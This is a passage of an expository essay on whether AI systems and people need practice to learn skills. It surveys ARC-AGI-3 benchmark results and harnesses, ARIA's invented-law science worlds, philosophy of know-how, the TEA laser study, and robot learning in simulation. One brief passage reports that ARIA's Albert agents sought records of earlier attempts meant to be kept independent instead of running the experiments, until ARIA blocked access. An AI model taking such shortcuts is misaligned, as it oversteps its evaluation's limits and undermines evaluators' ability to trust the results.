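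The designers also tried to make the games different from each other. They checked whether a single program could solve two games and still be at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. If it could, the games were probably too alike. Of the 135 games, 25 are public. The Foundation uses another 55 to test companies' models and keeps the remaining 55 for its own competition.

Each game has several levels, which get harder and build on each other. For each level that a model completes, the score is

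(human actions ÷ model's actions)²

with a cap slightly above 100%. If people need 10 actions and the model needs 20, it scores 25%, and if it needs 100, it scores 1%. In the official tests, the Foundation stops a model once it has used five times the human number, so the lowest score for a completed level is 4%. Later levels count for more. Thinking costs nothing, however long it takes, and neither do calculations that the model does without touching the game.

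The Foundation tested 486 members of the public in San Francisco to find out how many actions people need. It paid them $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they solved. Across all the sessions, they tried 414 candidate games. Participants had no instructions and only one attempt at each game. A typical attempt lasted about seven minutes.

The Foundation describes the games as 100% solvable by humans, meaning at least two of the ten people who tried each game completed it. The human figure for each level is roughly the median among people who finished that level, excluding those who got stuck. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester would score 48% on the public games. A model that scores 100% therefore does as well as a typical person who finishes and much better than the average tester.

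### From under 1% to 99.9%

When the Foundation released the test in March 2026, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. In a game with seven levels, a model that matched people on the first level and then got stuck would score 3.6%. So the best models mostly failed even the first level, which the designers had made easy enough for random moves to win sometimes.

The next models did no better. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 recorded attempts by two models that scored 0.43% and 0.18%. They often noticed what a key did but didn't work out what it was for. They also mistook the new games for old ones, including Tetris, Frogger and Pong, and wasted actions testing rules that didn't apply. This is similar to the version of Dubey's game with misleading pictures, except that the misleading associations came from the models rather than the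 game.

AI systems didn't always learn the right lesson from winning either. In one game, Opus 4.7 finished the first level in 37 actions while believing that a click teleported its character. The belief was false, but the level could be won despite it. On the second level, the model kept building on the same mistake and never recovered.

Some of the failures came from the *harness*, the software that shows the game to the model and passes on its moves. OpenAI found that the official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest part of the record when the record got too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead, the score of its model GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced only a sixth as much text. OpenAI has an interest in showing that the test understated its model's ability,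 but the explanation is plausible, because a learner that forgets why it made each move will struggle to use the result to choose the next one.

The Foundation has since reported results for two set-ups. Its Standard harness lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long histories. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, OpenAI's next flagship model scored 62.7% on the Standard harness in September and 99.9% on the Provider Adapter. At maximum effort on the Provider Adapter, it scored 98.6% and used fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average.

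Before the launch, the Foundation expected people to need fewer actions than machines, even in games the machines could solve. Instead, models that understood how a game worked usually needed about as few actions as people did. The models still cost much more, however. The 99.9% run cost about $340 per game, while the Foundation paid people about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

Astra's notes give some idea of how it learned. It recorded the positions of objects, the rules it had inferred and its unfinished plans in a compact shorthand of its own. Zeng, Wang and colleagues go further with the same idea in *Schema* (2026), a harness in which the model has to write its theory of the game as a computer program:

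1. The model writes a program that predicts what each action will do.
2. The harness runs the program on every action so far and reports any wrong predictions, which the model then corrects.
3. The model searches for a plan by running the program, without making any moves in the game.
4. The harness carries out the plan one action at a time and stops as soon as a prediction fails.

With Claude Fable 5, this raised the score on the public games from 58.7% to 99.2%. The lower score came from a harness that already let the model write code and keep notes. The model's total number of actions across the 183 levels was 57% of the combined human figures.

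Zeng and colleagues then removed parts of the harness to see which ones mattered, using the ten longest games and the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. The full version scored 72.9%. When the model had to describe its theory in prose instead of as a program, the score fell to 58.8%. In one level about fitting pieces together, the model needed 1,219 actions with prose and 279 with a program. Removing the check during step 4 lowered the score the most, to 52.4%. In one case, the model assumed that it could reuse a refuelling station, continued for 42 actions after the first sign that it was wrong, and ran out of fuel.

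Much of this efficiency comes from moving trials into a simulation that the learner builds for itself. This is still trial and error, but with far fewer trials in the game. The search in step 3 may try thousands of imagined moves, but only moves in the actual game count towards the score. The player also has to press some keys to learn what they do, because nothing on the screen explains them.

The same method reduces failures on DiG-bench, another set of games with hidden rules, which are played through short strings of text. At medium effort with a basic harness, GPT-6 Astra won 11 of the 21 public games and lost 96 lives. With Schema, it won 19 games and lost 34 lives.

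Scores have continued to rise since September. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI launched in November, has reached 100% on the Provider Adapter and 70.3% on the Standard harness. Claude Fable 5.2 leads on the Standard harness with 81.2%. Google's Gemini 4 Argon has the widest gap of the three between the two setups, scoring 97.5% on the Provider Adapter and 49.8% on the Standard harness. In early 2027, the Foundation plans to release a successor, ARC-AGI-4, whose tasks will require new ideas.

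### Whether the models had practised

Harlow's monkeys learned each new problem in one trial because they had already seen hundreds like it. The models may have had similar practice. *ARC-AGI-3* suggests that this happened with two earlier tests, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. In these tests, a model sees a few pairs of grids and has to infer the rule that turns one into the other. The official puzzles are secret, but a developer can ask a model to invent similar ones, solve them and check the answers. Training on millions of these solutions would leave very little that is new in the real test.

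Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think received a puzzle as plain numbers, but in its reasoning it called 3 "green" and 6 "magenta". ARC puzzles use those colours, and the prompt hadn't mentioned them. This is good evidence that the model's training data included such puzzles. It doesn't show how much they contributed to the model's score, or whether anyone had trained it on them deliberately.

The designers tried to prevent a repeat by making the private games harder than the public ones and giving them mostly different mechanics. They also found that preparing for particular games can have very uneven effects. With a harness that researchers had built around three public games, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another.

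Developers can still prepare models for this type of game in general. According to Zeng and colleagues, no model whose training data ends before the games came out has scored above 30% on the public games with the basic harness. Astra's higher scores could come from practice on similar games, a better model, or both, and outsiders can't tell which without knowing what was in its training data. Practice alone can't explain the difference between 62.7% and 99.9%, since the same model produced both scores. But OpenAI says it trains its models with their earlier reasoning kept, so the Provider Adapter matches the conditions Astra was trained in.

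A model that had never seen a game of this kind would still have a lot of relevant experience. Language models are trained on large amounts of text about games, puzzles and programming, and reinforcement learning then gives them practice at solving problems. The human testers also had relevant experience, since most adults have played plenty of games and have spent their whole lives among objects that move and collide.

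People also saw the games as pictures, while the models usually received 4,096 numbers. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (Banwait, 2026) tested how much this matters by giving Gemini 3.1 Pro the first level of one game in different forms. With only the numbers, the model used between 200 and 300 actions and failed. With a picture, it needed 12 to 24 actions, and with a description of the layout and the ability to write code, it needed six. People take about ten. Each result comes from a single trial, so the exact figures mean little, but the difference between the first two is large. *ARC-AGI-3* disputes that the format holds models back, because the jump to 97.1% happened with the same numbers as input. The two findings are compatible if a good strategy can make up for an awkward format.

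Counting actions measures only part of what Chollet's definition requires, because it leaves out what the learner knew before the game began. Astra needed less experience of each game than people did, but nobody knows whether it needed less overall, including earlier experience. It learned almost from nothing if the domain is a single private game, but it may have had more practice than any living person if the domain is grid puzzle games in general.

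The games also suit a learner that thinks a lot and acts little. They involve no chance, so an action that worked once will work again in the same situation. One trial can therefore settle a question, whereas in medicine that might take hundreds of patients. The model can also think for as long as it needs between actions, while a cyclist who is losing balance has to react immediately. ARC Prize acknowledges that the games' fixed rules and goals don't represent the complexity of the real world, and it doesn't claim that Astra has general intelligence.

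### Worlds with invented laws

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set up a test closer to scientific research. ARIA's *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026) describes five virtual worlds, for chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics and causal relationships. ARIA gave each world about five rules completely unlike those on Earth. A model that relied on the chemistry in its training data would get the wrong answers, so it had to run experiments.

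ARIA built a system called Albert, in which copies of a language model take different roles. One makes initial observations. Another proposes hypotheses and experiments, a third chooses which to test, and a fourth carries out the test with three to six simulated instruments. When the record gets too long, a fifth condenses it. The cycle repeats until Albert decides it has found all the rules, up to a limit of 24 hours.

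The two leading models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, did best in different worlds. GPT-5.5 found all five chemistry rules, while Gemini found two. Gemini found every rule in the causal world, and GPT-5.5 missed one. In ecology, physics and genetics, neither found more than three of the five rules, and there were some rules that no model found.

These results count against the view that language models can only repeat or slightly extend laws they have read about. ARIA worried that the worlds might accidentally favour the models, especially if models had helped to create them, but a set of rules unlike anything on Earth is hard to find by recall alone. The same model, GPT-5.5, scored 0.43% on ARC-AGI-3. The tasks are too different to compare directly, but Albert kept a record of its experiments and condensed it when necessary, while the official harness for the ARC-AGI-3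 games lacked this kind of memory at the time.

The scoring was generous, however. ARIA ran each model three times in each world and counted only the best run. A model with a one-in-three chance of finding every rule in one run would have about a 70% chance of doing so at least once in three runs. ARIA also took no points off for wrong rules, so a theory with five true laws and five false ones would get full marks, even though a chemist using it wouldn't know which five to trust. Partly correct rules earned nothing, though.

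In early runs, the system's agents sometimes looked for records of previous attempts instead of repeating the experiments. ARIA blocked access to those records because the attempts were meant to be independent. In a real laboratory, reading old records would usually be sensible, and the agent would then rely on earlier trials instead of running its own.

The score for finding rules doesn't depend on how many experiments Albert ran, so it doesn't measure how little experience the models needed. A separate test deducted points for each experiment. Albert had to mix 40 base compounds, which interacted in unexpected ways, to make the best material it could. ARIA ran this test 50 times for each model and set-up. Scores improved surprisingly little when the models could write their own code or keep notes on strategy from one run to the next. Code sometimes helped Albert search for better mixtures,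 but in other runs Albert spent most of its time fixing its own programs.

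## Whether instructions and demonstrations can replace practice

The British philosopher Gilbert Ryle argued in *The Concept of Mind* (1949) that knowing how to do something does not consist in knowing facts about it. In his terms, the riders in the reversed-bicycle experiment knew *that* one turns the handlebar away from the lean, but they didn't know *how* to ride the bicycle. The further claim that only practice can produce a skill doesn't follow from this distinction and needs its own evidence.

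### Know-how and tacit knowledge

Ryle attacked the idea that people act intelligently by first considering a rule and then applying it. He objected that considering a rule is itself something people do well or badly. A chess player can recall the wrong advice, or recall good advice a move too late. If she had to consider a second rule to choose the right advice, she would need a third to choose the second, and so on, and she would never move. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* sets out one version of this argument, with the premise that people must contemplate a fact in order to use it. A driver who brakes at a red light without thinking about the law seems to be a counterexample to that premise.

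According to Ryle, someone who knows how to ride is able to ride. This doesn't make practice necessary, because an ability is what someone can do now, however they acquired it. People usually acquire abilities by practising. But if someone copies AlphaZero's trained network onto a second computer, the copy can play as well as the original without having played a game, although the original needed 44 million games to reach that strength.

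Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson rejected Ryle's distinction in 2001. In their view, a cyclist who knows how to ride knows the fact that a certain way of moving is a way for her to ride a bicycle. They add that she must grasp this fact in a practical form, which someone who has only read about cycling does not. Navarro (2021), in *Knowing how to*, describes their account as highly contested. Critics often complain that the "practical form" is just Ryle's ability under another name. Stanley later suggested that automatic mechanisms apply a person's factual knowledge, so nobody has to consider an endless series of rules. *Problems with Intellectualism* replies that such mechanisms can't account for skilful action.

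Stanley and Williamson's view that skill is factual knowledge doesn't imply that instructions are enough to teach it, because a sentence can express the right fact without giving the reader a practical grasp of it. It also doesn't imply that practice is necessary. According to *Ryle, Stanley, Bach* (2012), a blog post about a review of Stanley's later book, he also holds that learning how to do something involves learning a fact, but that getting better at it need not. If so, a surgeon's thousandth operation could improve her technique without teaching her any new fact.

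The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi introduced the term *tacit knowledge* for knowledge that a person uses in doing something but can't fully put into words. In *Personal Knowledge* (1958), he gave a rule that cyclists follow without knowing it. To hold a given lean steady, a rider must steer along a curve of radius

r = v² ÷ (g × tan θ)

where v is the speed, θ the lean from the vertical and g the acceleration of a falling body. A rider leaning by 5 degrees needs a radius of about 10.5 metres at 3 metres per second, and about 42 metres at twice that speed. Polanyi thought that the formula would not help a learner, who can't work it out and turn the handlebar before she falls.

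A computer with a sensor that measures the bicycle's lean can do the calculation in time, and engineers have built robots that keep a bicycle upright in roughly this way. Whether knowledge has to stay tacit therefore depends partly on who or what is using it. Polanyi's example is good evidence that a person can't learn to cycle from words alone, but much weaker evidence that every possible rider would need to practise.

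### Laboratories that copied a laser

In *The TEA Set*, the sociologist Harry Collins (1974) studied how laboratories learned to build a new device, the TEA laser. It sends an electrical pulse through gas at atmospheric pressure, and the pulse must be too short for an arc, or sustained spark, to form. A Canadian defence laboratory announced the first one in early 1970. By the summer of 1971, Collins had found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to. He interviewed people at all of them, and later at the five North American laboratories that had passed the technique to Britain.

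Nobody he spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, although several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned one that already had a working laser, or had exchanged staff with it. Scientists twice tried to learn from someone who had all the details but had never built the laser himself, and failed both times. Someone who had built the simpler version could build another in a few days.

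Authors deliberately left some details out of the written sources. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that an article contains enough to prove its authors have succeeded, but never enough for others to do the same. Other details were missing because nobody knew they mattered. In Physics Today's *Q&A*, Collins gives the example of the wire between a heavy capacitor and the top electrode. People who had seen a working laser built a metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode, but people working from a circuit diagram naturally stood it on the bench, which made the wire too long for the laser to work.

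Information could also mislead. One source laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the shape had to be very exact. One laboratory found the electrodes impossible to make. Another had built a working laser with electrodes filed roughly to shape using templates, and an American laboratory had built one with lengths of aluminium banister rail.

Much of this knowledge was not tacit in Polanyi's sense, since anyone who knows that the wire must be short can write it down in one sentence. A good physicist might even have worked it out, because a longer wire has more inductance, which slows the pulse and gives an arc time to form. If most of the circuit's inductance comes from that wire, making it nine times as long makes the pulse last about three times as long. But the physicist would first have to suspect the wire rather than one of the machine's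 many other features. One builder told Collins that he had four conflicting theories of how his lasers worked.

Collins's study is strong evidence that the papers available at the time were not enough to build a working laser. It is weaker evidence that practice is necessary, because visiting another laboratory could save a group some failures. Visits didn't prevent all failures, though. One group built what looked like an exact copy of a working laser, couldn't get it to work and gave up. Collins accepts that a laboratory could in principle reinvent the laser without help. He also says his example probably suited his argument unusually well, because the field was new and experimental.

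The study also doesn't show how much a better paper could have helped. A later article included scale drawings, photographs and part numbers. An American university laboratory set out to follow it, but first telephoned the authors to check whether the dimensions had to be so exact.

In a later book, Collins argued that some tacit knowledge belongs to a community rather than to any one person, as Taber (2013) explains in a review. If so, a newcomer may need to spend time with people who have the skill, which is still different from having to repeat all their failures.

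### Novices with and without AI advice

A language model can answer follow-up questions, so it might supply some of what the laser papers left out. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of this kind of help. From June to August 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience worked on a series of biology tasks without a teacher. They had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. In one group, 77 people could use leading AI models and the internet, while the other 76 could use only the internet. Everyone could attempt each task as often as they liked.

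Four people with AI access (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the core sequence of tasks. Two more completions in the AI group would have put it ahead. The completion rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI advice cutting the rate by three quarters or more than doubling it.

The researchers had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. About 75 people per group would have given them a 90% chance of detecting that difference. But only 6.6% of the internet group finished. At that rate, a standard calculation shows that they would have needed about 350 people per group for the same chance of detecting a doubling. The trial is reasonable evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not triple the number of novices who finished, but it can't rule out a moderate benefit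 or harm.

Results on parts of the work are more informative because more people got that far. In one task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3% of the others, although a gap of that size could be due to chance. The AI group also succeeded about six days earlier and in fewer attempts. Across four of the tasks, the researchers tracked 22 stages, and more of the AI group than of the others reached 21 of them. After the trial, Hong and colleagues combined the data from all the tasks and estimated that AI access made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis because so few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than one planned in advance.

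The trial compares practice with and without AI advice, so it can't show whether anyone could have done the work without practising. But the group with AI advice made fewer attempts in one task, which suggests that advice can replace some practice. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, and Hong and colleagues suggest that people may learn hands-on skills better by watching someone than by reading text. That seems plausible, but the ratings don't measure how much the videos improved people's work.

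The researchers had expected novices to struggle with the task that had the 55.3% success rate, because people traditionally learn it from a mentor. But more than half of the internet group managed it with online material and their own attempts. Other tasks were harder than expected. It is therefore risky to assume that a task needs a teacher just because people usually learn it from one.

### Why a learner that only copies can fail

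A single demonstration is enough for the combination lock because the code stays the same, but folding towels is harder for a robot because a towel never lands in quite the same shape twice.

*Foundation Models in Robotics* (2026) defines learning from demonstration as acquiring a skill by observing or imitating an expert. In its simplest form, *behaviour cloning*, the learner receives recordings of what the expert saw and did. It then learns to predict the expert's action in each situation.

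Suppose a car learns to steer from recordings of a driver who always stays in the middle of the lane. If the car drifts slightly to the right, it has no examples of steering back to follow, because the driver never drifted. The car is therefore more likely to choose the wrong action, which may take it further from anything in the recordings.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed how much damage this can do. Let T be the number of steps in a task, and let ε be the learner's chance of a wrong action at each step, measured in situations that the expert reaches. If each step costs at most one point, copying can cost up to

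T² × ε

points more than the expert's performance. With 100 steps and an error rate of 0.1%, the limit is 100² × 0.001 = 10.

The loss can grow with the square of the task's length because a longer task makes a mistake more likely and leaves more steps to lose after it. In 100 steps, the chance of at least one mistake is about 9.5%. A learner that can never recover loses every step from the mistake onward, which is about half the run on average. The expected loss is therefore about 4.9 steps, just under half the limit.

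A learner can do better if it practises and an expert corrects it. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, describe a method called DAgger:

1. The expert performs the task, and the learner trains on the recordings.
2. The learner attempts the task itself.
3. For each situation the learner got into, the expert gives the action they would have taken there.
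4. The learner trains again on all the data so far, then returns to step 2.

The car from the example would reach the edge of the lane in step 2 and find out in step 3 how to steer back. The extra cost for a learner that has practised like this is at most

u × T × ε

where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert acts from then on. If u is 1, the limit for 100 steps and a 0.1% error rate is 0.1 instead of 10. For 1,000 steps, it rises to 1, while the limit for pure copying rises to 1,000, which guarantees nothing.

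This comparison overstates the benefit of practice in two ways. First, u is small only if the expert could recover from the mistake, as a driver can after drifting to the edge of a lane but not after going off a cliff. If one mistake can ruin the rest of the task, u may be as large as T, and the limit is 10 again. Second, the learner that copies has to reach a 0.1% error rate in situations the expert got into, while the one that practises has to reach it in situations it got itself into, which may be harder. Both limits are also worst cases, so practice won't necessarily reduce errors a hundredfold.

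Later work narrowed the gap between copying an expert and practicing. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows that, even without practice, the error from copying can grow only in proportion to the length of the task. This requires that the expert follow one fixed rule with no random choices, and that the rule be among those the learner considers.

Suppose there are a million possible rules, and the learner watches 1,000 complete demonstrations and keeps a rule that fits them all. A rule that departs from the expert's actions in more than 1.7% of runs has less than a 0.983¹⁰⁰⁰ chance of fitting every demonstration, or about one in 28 million. The chance that any of the million rules is this bad and still fits is therefore less than 4%. So the learner's rule will almost certainly match the expert from start to finish in at least 98.3% of runs. Even if all the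 remaining runs fail completely, the average loss is at most 1.7 steps in a 100-step run, or 17 in a 1,000-step run.

This is consistent with the earlier result because the two analyses hold different quantities fixed. Ross and Bagnell fixed the error rate per step, and a rate of 0.1% can lead to errors in nearly 10% of 100-step runs. Foster and colleagues fixed the number of demonstrations. A longer demonstration gives the learner more chances to detect a bad rule, so the share of runs that go wrong need not grow with the length of the task.

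However, if the expert follows a separate rule at each of the 100 steps, the learner has 100 rules to find, and the number of demonstrations needed can again grow with the square of the task's length. The same can happen if the expert makes some choices at random. Foster and colleagues also accept that practice with correction probably has benefits that their assumptions miss. One likely reason is that recordings may leave out something the expert relied on, such as how tight a screw felt, and then no number of recordings will let the learner find the expert's rule. Even in the best case, copying requires a large amount of the expert's experience in place of the learner's own trials.

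### Robots that learn from their own attempts

Robotics companies now often train a robot on demonstrations first and then let it practise. *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from the company Physical Intelligence that controls a pair of robot arms. Its model takes camera images and a written instruction and produces movements. The company trained the model on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many robots, then on demonstrations of the particular task.

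The robot then made its own attempts, and people recorded whether each one succeeded. In some attempts, an expert took over by remote control when the robot went wrong. Physical Intelligence explains elsewhere that this coaching has to show the robot how to recover from mistakes it actually makes, which is also the reasoning behind DAgger.

A second model learned to estimate, at each moment, how far the robot was from finishing. If an action brought the robot closer to finishing than expected, the system labelled it good. This let the robot learn from the useful parts of a failed attempt, and from the difference between a slow success and a fast one.

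| Task | Practice after the demonstrations | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Folding T-shirts and shorts | Two rounds of 300 attempts | 50% more items per hour |
| Assembling boxes | Two rounds, each with 600 attempts alone and 360 with corrections | Twice as many boxes per hour |
| Making espresso | Attempts alone and with corrections | More than twice as many per hour, about half the failures |
| Folding varied laundry | Attempts alone and with corrections | More than twice as many items per hour, about half the failures |

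In another test, the robot had to fold a T-shirt with the collar facing up, from a starting position where the version trained on demonstrations often failed. After two rounds of 600 attempts, with no corrections or new demonstrations, it succeeded 97% of the time.

The company was measuring its own system, and practice didn't help at every stage: the robot assembled fewer boxes per hour after the first round than before. Amin and colleagues also didn't compare practice with an equal number of extra demonstrations, so some of the gain may have come from more data. More data can't explain all of it, because two other learning methods used the same data on T-shirts and shorts and struggled to improve on the version trained on demonstrations. Practice can also make a robot better than its demonstrator, whereas a robot that only copies a person will at best be about as fast and reliable as that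 person.

A more recent system, described in *Achieve What You Imagined* (2026), showed a similar pattern. Its average success on four real-robot tasks was 43.4% after demonstrations and rose to 75.1% after reinforcement learning that used feedback from a learned world model. Success rose from 22% to 68% on a task with a laptop, and from 95% to 100% on a task with a toy duck. Demonstrations of the task aren't always necessary. *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (2026) reports that success rose from 1.6% to 74.4% through reinforcement learning alone, in simulation.

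Practice seems to matter most for the parts of a task that need precision. Physical Intelligence's *Precise Manipulation with Efficient Online RL* (2026) gives the example of a screwdriver, which may be easy to pick up but is much harder to line up quickly with a tiny screw. An error too small to matter when the robot reaches for the handle makes it miss the screw.

Sometimes better instructions are enough. In an early test of a later Physical Intelligence model, presented in *π0.7* (2026), a robot succeeded at using an air fryer only 5% of the time. According to BusinessGhana's *Physical Intelligence, a hot robotics startup*, one of the researchers spent about half an hour improving the explanation of the task, and success rose to 95% without further training. This is one researcher's account of one task, but such a large change suggests that the robot could already make the necessary movements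 and had lacked clear instructions about which ones to make. The researcher presumably found the better wording by trying versions on the robot, so the process still involved trial and error, though the researcher learned from it rather than the robot.

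## Calculation, simulation and tests of parts in place of full trials

A robot that practises on real objects breaks some of them, wears out its joints and needs somebody to put everything back after each attempt. In a simulation it can make thousands of attempts at once without these problems, but the simulated task may differ from the real one.

### When a simulation can replace a trial

Astronomers can say decades ahead where the shadow of an eclipse will fall, to within a few kilometres. They can do this because four conditions hold:

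1. They know the rules that govern the process, in this case the laws of gravity and motion.
2. A computer can apply those rules in as much detail as the question requires.
3. They can measure the starting state. Lasers, for example, give the distance to the Moon to within centimetres.
4. Small errors grow slowly. An error in the positions of the planets takes about five million years to grow by a factor of 2.7.

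If one of these fails, calculation may not be enough. A tossed coin obeys simple mechanics, but hardly anyone can measure how a thumb is about to flick it.

The conditions are strict because they are for predicting one particular outcome, and a learner often needs less than that. A robot doesn't have to predict exactly how a cup will slide, as long as what it learned in simulation also works on real cups.

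### OpenAI's cube-solving hand

*Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI taught a five-fingered robot hand to solve a Rubik's cube. An ordinary program worked out which faces to turn, so the hand only had to turn them without dropping the cube. All of the hand's practice, about 13,000 years, took place in simulation.

The researchers knew that their simulated cube was inaccurate. The pieces of a real cube press on each other, stick and give a little, and the team did not try to match this behaviour exactly. Instead, they varied sizes, frictions and other properties in the simulation, and the software widened the ranges each time the hand's control program did well. A program that can handle thousands of different simulated cubes may be able to handle the real one as another variation.

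OpenAI then gave the real hand ten trials, each with 26 turns of a face and 17 flips of the whole cube. The best version completed at least half of the sequence in six trials and all of it in two. It averaged 26.8 of the 43 steps, against 1.8 for a version trained on ranges that people had set. However, the best version had also trained for months instead of two weeks. With equal training, the averages were 3.8 and 1.8.

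Those results depended on a cube with sensors inside it. When the hand had to rely on cameras to see how far each face had turned, it got halfway in two of ten trials and finished in none. The team also needed some real data to build the simulation. They recorded the joints of the real hand as it moved freely, then adjusted the simulated hand to match, which improved performance significantly.

Further simulations showed that the program was still learning while it worked. Its first flip was the slowest, and it then sped up by about 1.6 seconds, to roughly four seconds per flip. When the researchers wiped its memory partway through, it had to adjust again. Practice on many different cubes had taught it to work out the properties of whichever cube it was holding. It therefore did some of its trial and error in the first few seconds of the task, when it was also most likely to fail.

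### Robots trained in simulation since then

Simulation now works best for walking. According to *Closing the Reality Gap* (2026), it has led to widespread industrial use of two-legged and four-legged robots, but handling objects with robot fingers remains difficult. Rayyan, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *FetchMan* that a walking robot mostly touches the floor with its feet and can balance using a few simple measurements. A robot that picks things up has to deal with much more complicated contact and usually has to recognise objects through a camera.

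Rayyan and colleagues trained a humanoid robot to walk up to a bowl and pick it up, without using any data from a real robot. A scripted program produced 150,000 demonstrations, or 650 hours of robot experience, in about as many simulated rooms. This took about 40 hours on one graphics processor. Copying the demonstrations gave a success rate of 67% in simulation, and the last 100,000 demonstrations did not improve it. The scripted program had access to information that the robot couldn't observe, such as the current stage of the task. Reinforcement learning in simulation then raised the rate to 83%.

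On the real robot, the trained program succeeded in 73.3% of 30 attempts. With so few attempts, the drop from 83% could easily be chance. Other versions dropped far more. Without the reinforcement learning, changing the component that interprets camera images cut success from 67% to 42% in simulation, but from 56.7% to zero on the real robot. The simulation ranked the two versions correctly, but the researchers learned only from real attempts that one of them was useless.

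Some failures happen because the simulation leaves out part of the physics. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation Skills from Imperfect Simulations* (Hsieh, Hsieh and colleagues, 2025) describes an attempt to teach a robot hand to drive screws. Screw threads are hard to simulate, so the researchers replaced the screw with a handle on a simple hinge. The hand practised on it for 1.5 billion steps, or about 2.4 years at its normal speed. With a real screwdriver, it made 41.6% of the necessary turns on average and never finished the job. The researchers then recorded 72 real attempts, roughly three hours in total, in which the hand used its simulated skill while a person moved the arm. A new program that learned from these recordings and could also use the hand's sense of touch made 95% of the turns.

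In other cases, the simulated physics seems good enough, but the robot cannot tell what is happening around it. Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *DEXTERA*, trained a program that closed a laptop in 96% of simulated attempts but only 30% of real ones. They also took motions that had worked in simulation, adjusted them for the real laptop's position, and replayed them on the real robot. All 30 attempts succeeded. The simulated laptop must have moved much like the real one, so the problem was probably how the program responded to its sensors. *SimToolReal* (2026) tested a simulation-trained hand on 24 tasks with tools it had never handled. The most common failure, at 43.7% of all failures, was losing track of the tool's position. *Where to Touch, How to Contact* (2026) reports 100% success at pushing most of its objects and 88% at a harder repositioning task, and it also gives tracking errors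 as a suspected cause of failure.

Adding a little real data to training in simulation often helps a great deal. Across six tasks and three learning methods, Wu and colleagues found that the average success rate on real robots was 29.2% after training in simulation alone and 61.9% after they added real demonstrations.

Simulated data can be better than real data because it is easier to vary. In *Zero-HLM* (2026), a humanoid that learned from 100 simulated demonstrations did about as well as one that learned from 100 real ones, with success rates of 43.3% and 46.7%. When the researchers moved the robot's starting point or changed the table and objects, training on 800 varied simulated demonstrations gave a success rate of 69%, compared with 23% for the 100 real ones. The comparison favours simulation because it used eight times as many demonstrations, although being able to produce that many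 easily is much of simulation's advantage.

What the robot practises can matter too. In *Skill2Real* (He, Ma and colleagues, 2026), an AI agent learned reusable skills in simulation, such as ways of handling objects, and combined them into programs for longer tasks. On a real robot arm, the skills raised average completion of four tasks from 27.5% to 78.75%, with no further learning.

### Protein structures

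A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids that folds into a particular shape. Biologists want to know the shape because it largely determines what the protein does. Physicists know the laws that govern the folding, so in principle a computer could calculate the shape without any new experiment.

Protein folding is hard to simulate because it takes so much calculation. A simulation that follows every atom advances in steps of about two femtoseconds (two millionths of a billionth of a second), so one millisecond of folding takes 500 billion steps, and many proteins need longer than that to fold. In 2011 researchers at D. E. Shaw Research used a purpose-built supercomputer to simulate 12 small proteins that fold unusually fast. The simulated chains reached shapes close to the real ones, so the known rules are roughly good enough where computers can apply them.

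DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, a neural network, solved much of the problem in 2020 by another route. It learned from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that then held about 170,000 structures, which experimenters had worked out since the 1970s, mostly by firing X-rays at crystals. The program also compares a protein with related ones from other species. If two positions in the chain tend to change together during evolution, they probably touch in the folded shape. In a blind test on unpublished structures, its typical error was about one ångström, less than the width of an atom.

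AlphaFold shows that a system can skip the experiment on a new protein when it has the results of many experiments on others. Other people ran those experiments, and replacing the archive of structures they produced would cost $17 billion at $100,000 per structure, a common rough estimate. AlphaFold also draws on the results of evolution, because the related proteins it uses are ones that survived.

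A better learner might have needed fewer structures. Ahdritz and colleagues built OpenFold, an open copy of the system, and trained it on deliberately limited sets of structures. It generalised surprisingly well, even after they removed nearly all examples of some common building blocks of protein shapes, so 170,000 structures cannot be taken as the minimum. But OpenFold's design came from a system already known to work, and finding that design had taken experiments with the full archive.

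The predictions also don't replace every later experiment. Terwilliger and colleagues compared AlphaFold's predictions with data from X-ray experiments. Many matched very closely, but some that the program rated highly reliable were distorted or had parts at the wrong angle. They recommend treating the predictions as exceptionally useful hypotheses.

### The limit set by chaos

A system is *chaotic* if the gap between two nearly identical starting states grows exponentially, the property that Stochastic Lifestyle's *How chaotic is chaos?* treats as the key one. An error that starts at size δ has then grown after time t to

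δ × e^(λt)

where λ measures how fast errors grow. If a forecast is useful until the error reaches Δ, it lasts for

t = ln(Δ ÷ δ) ÷ λ

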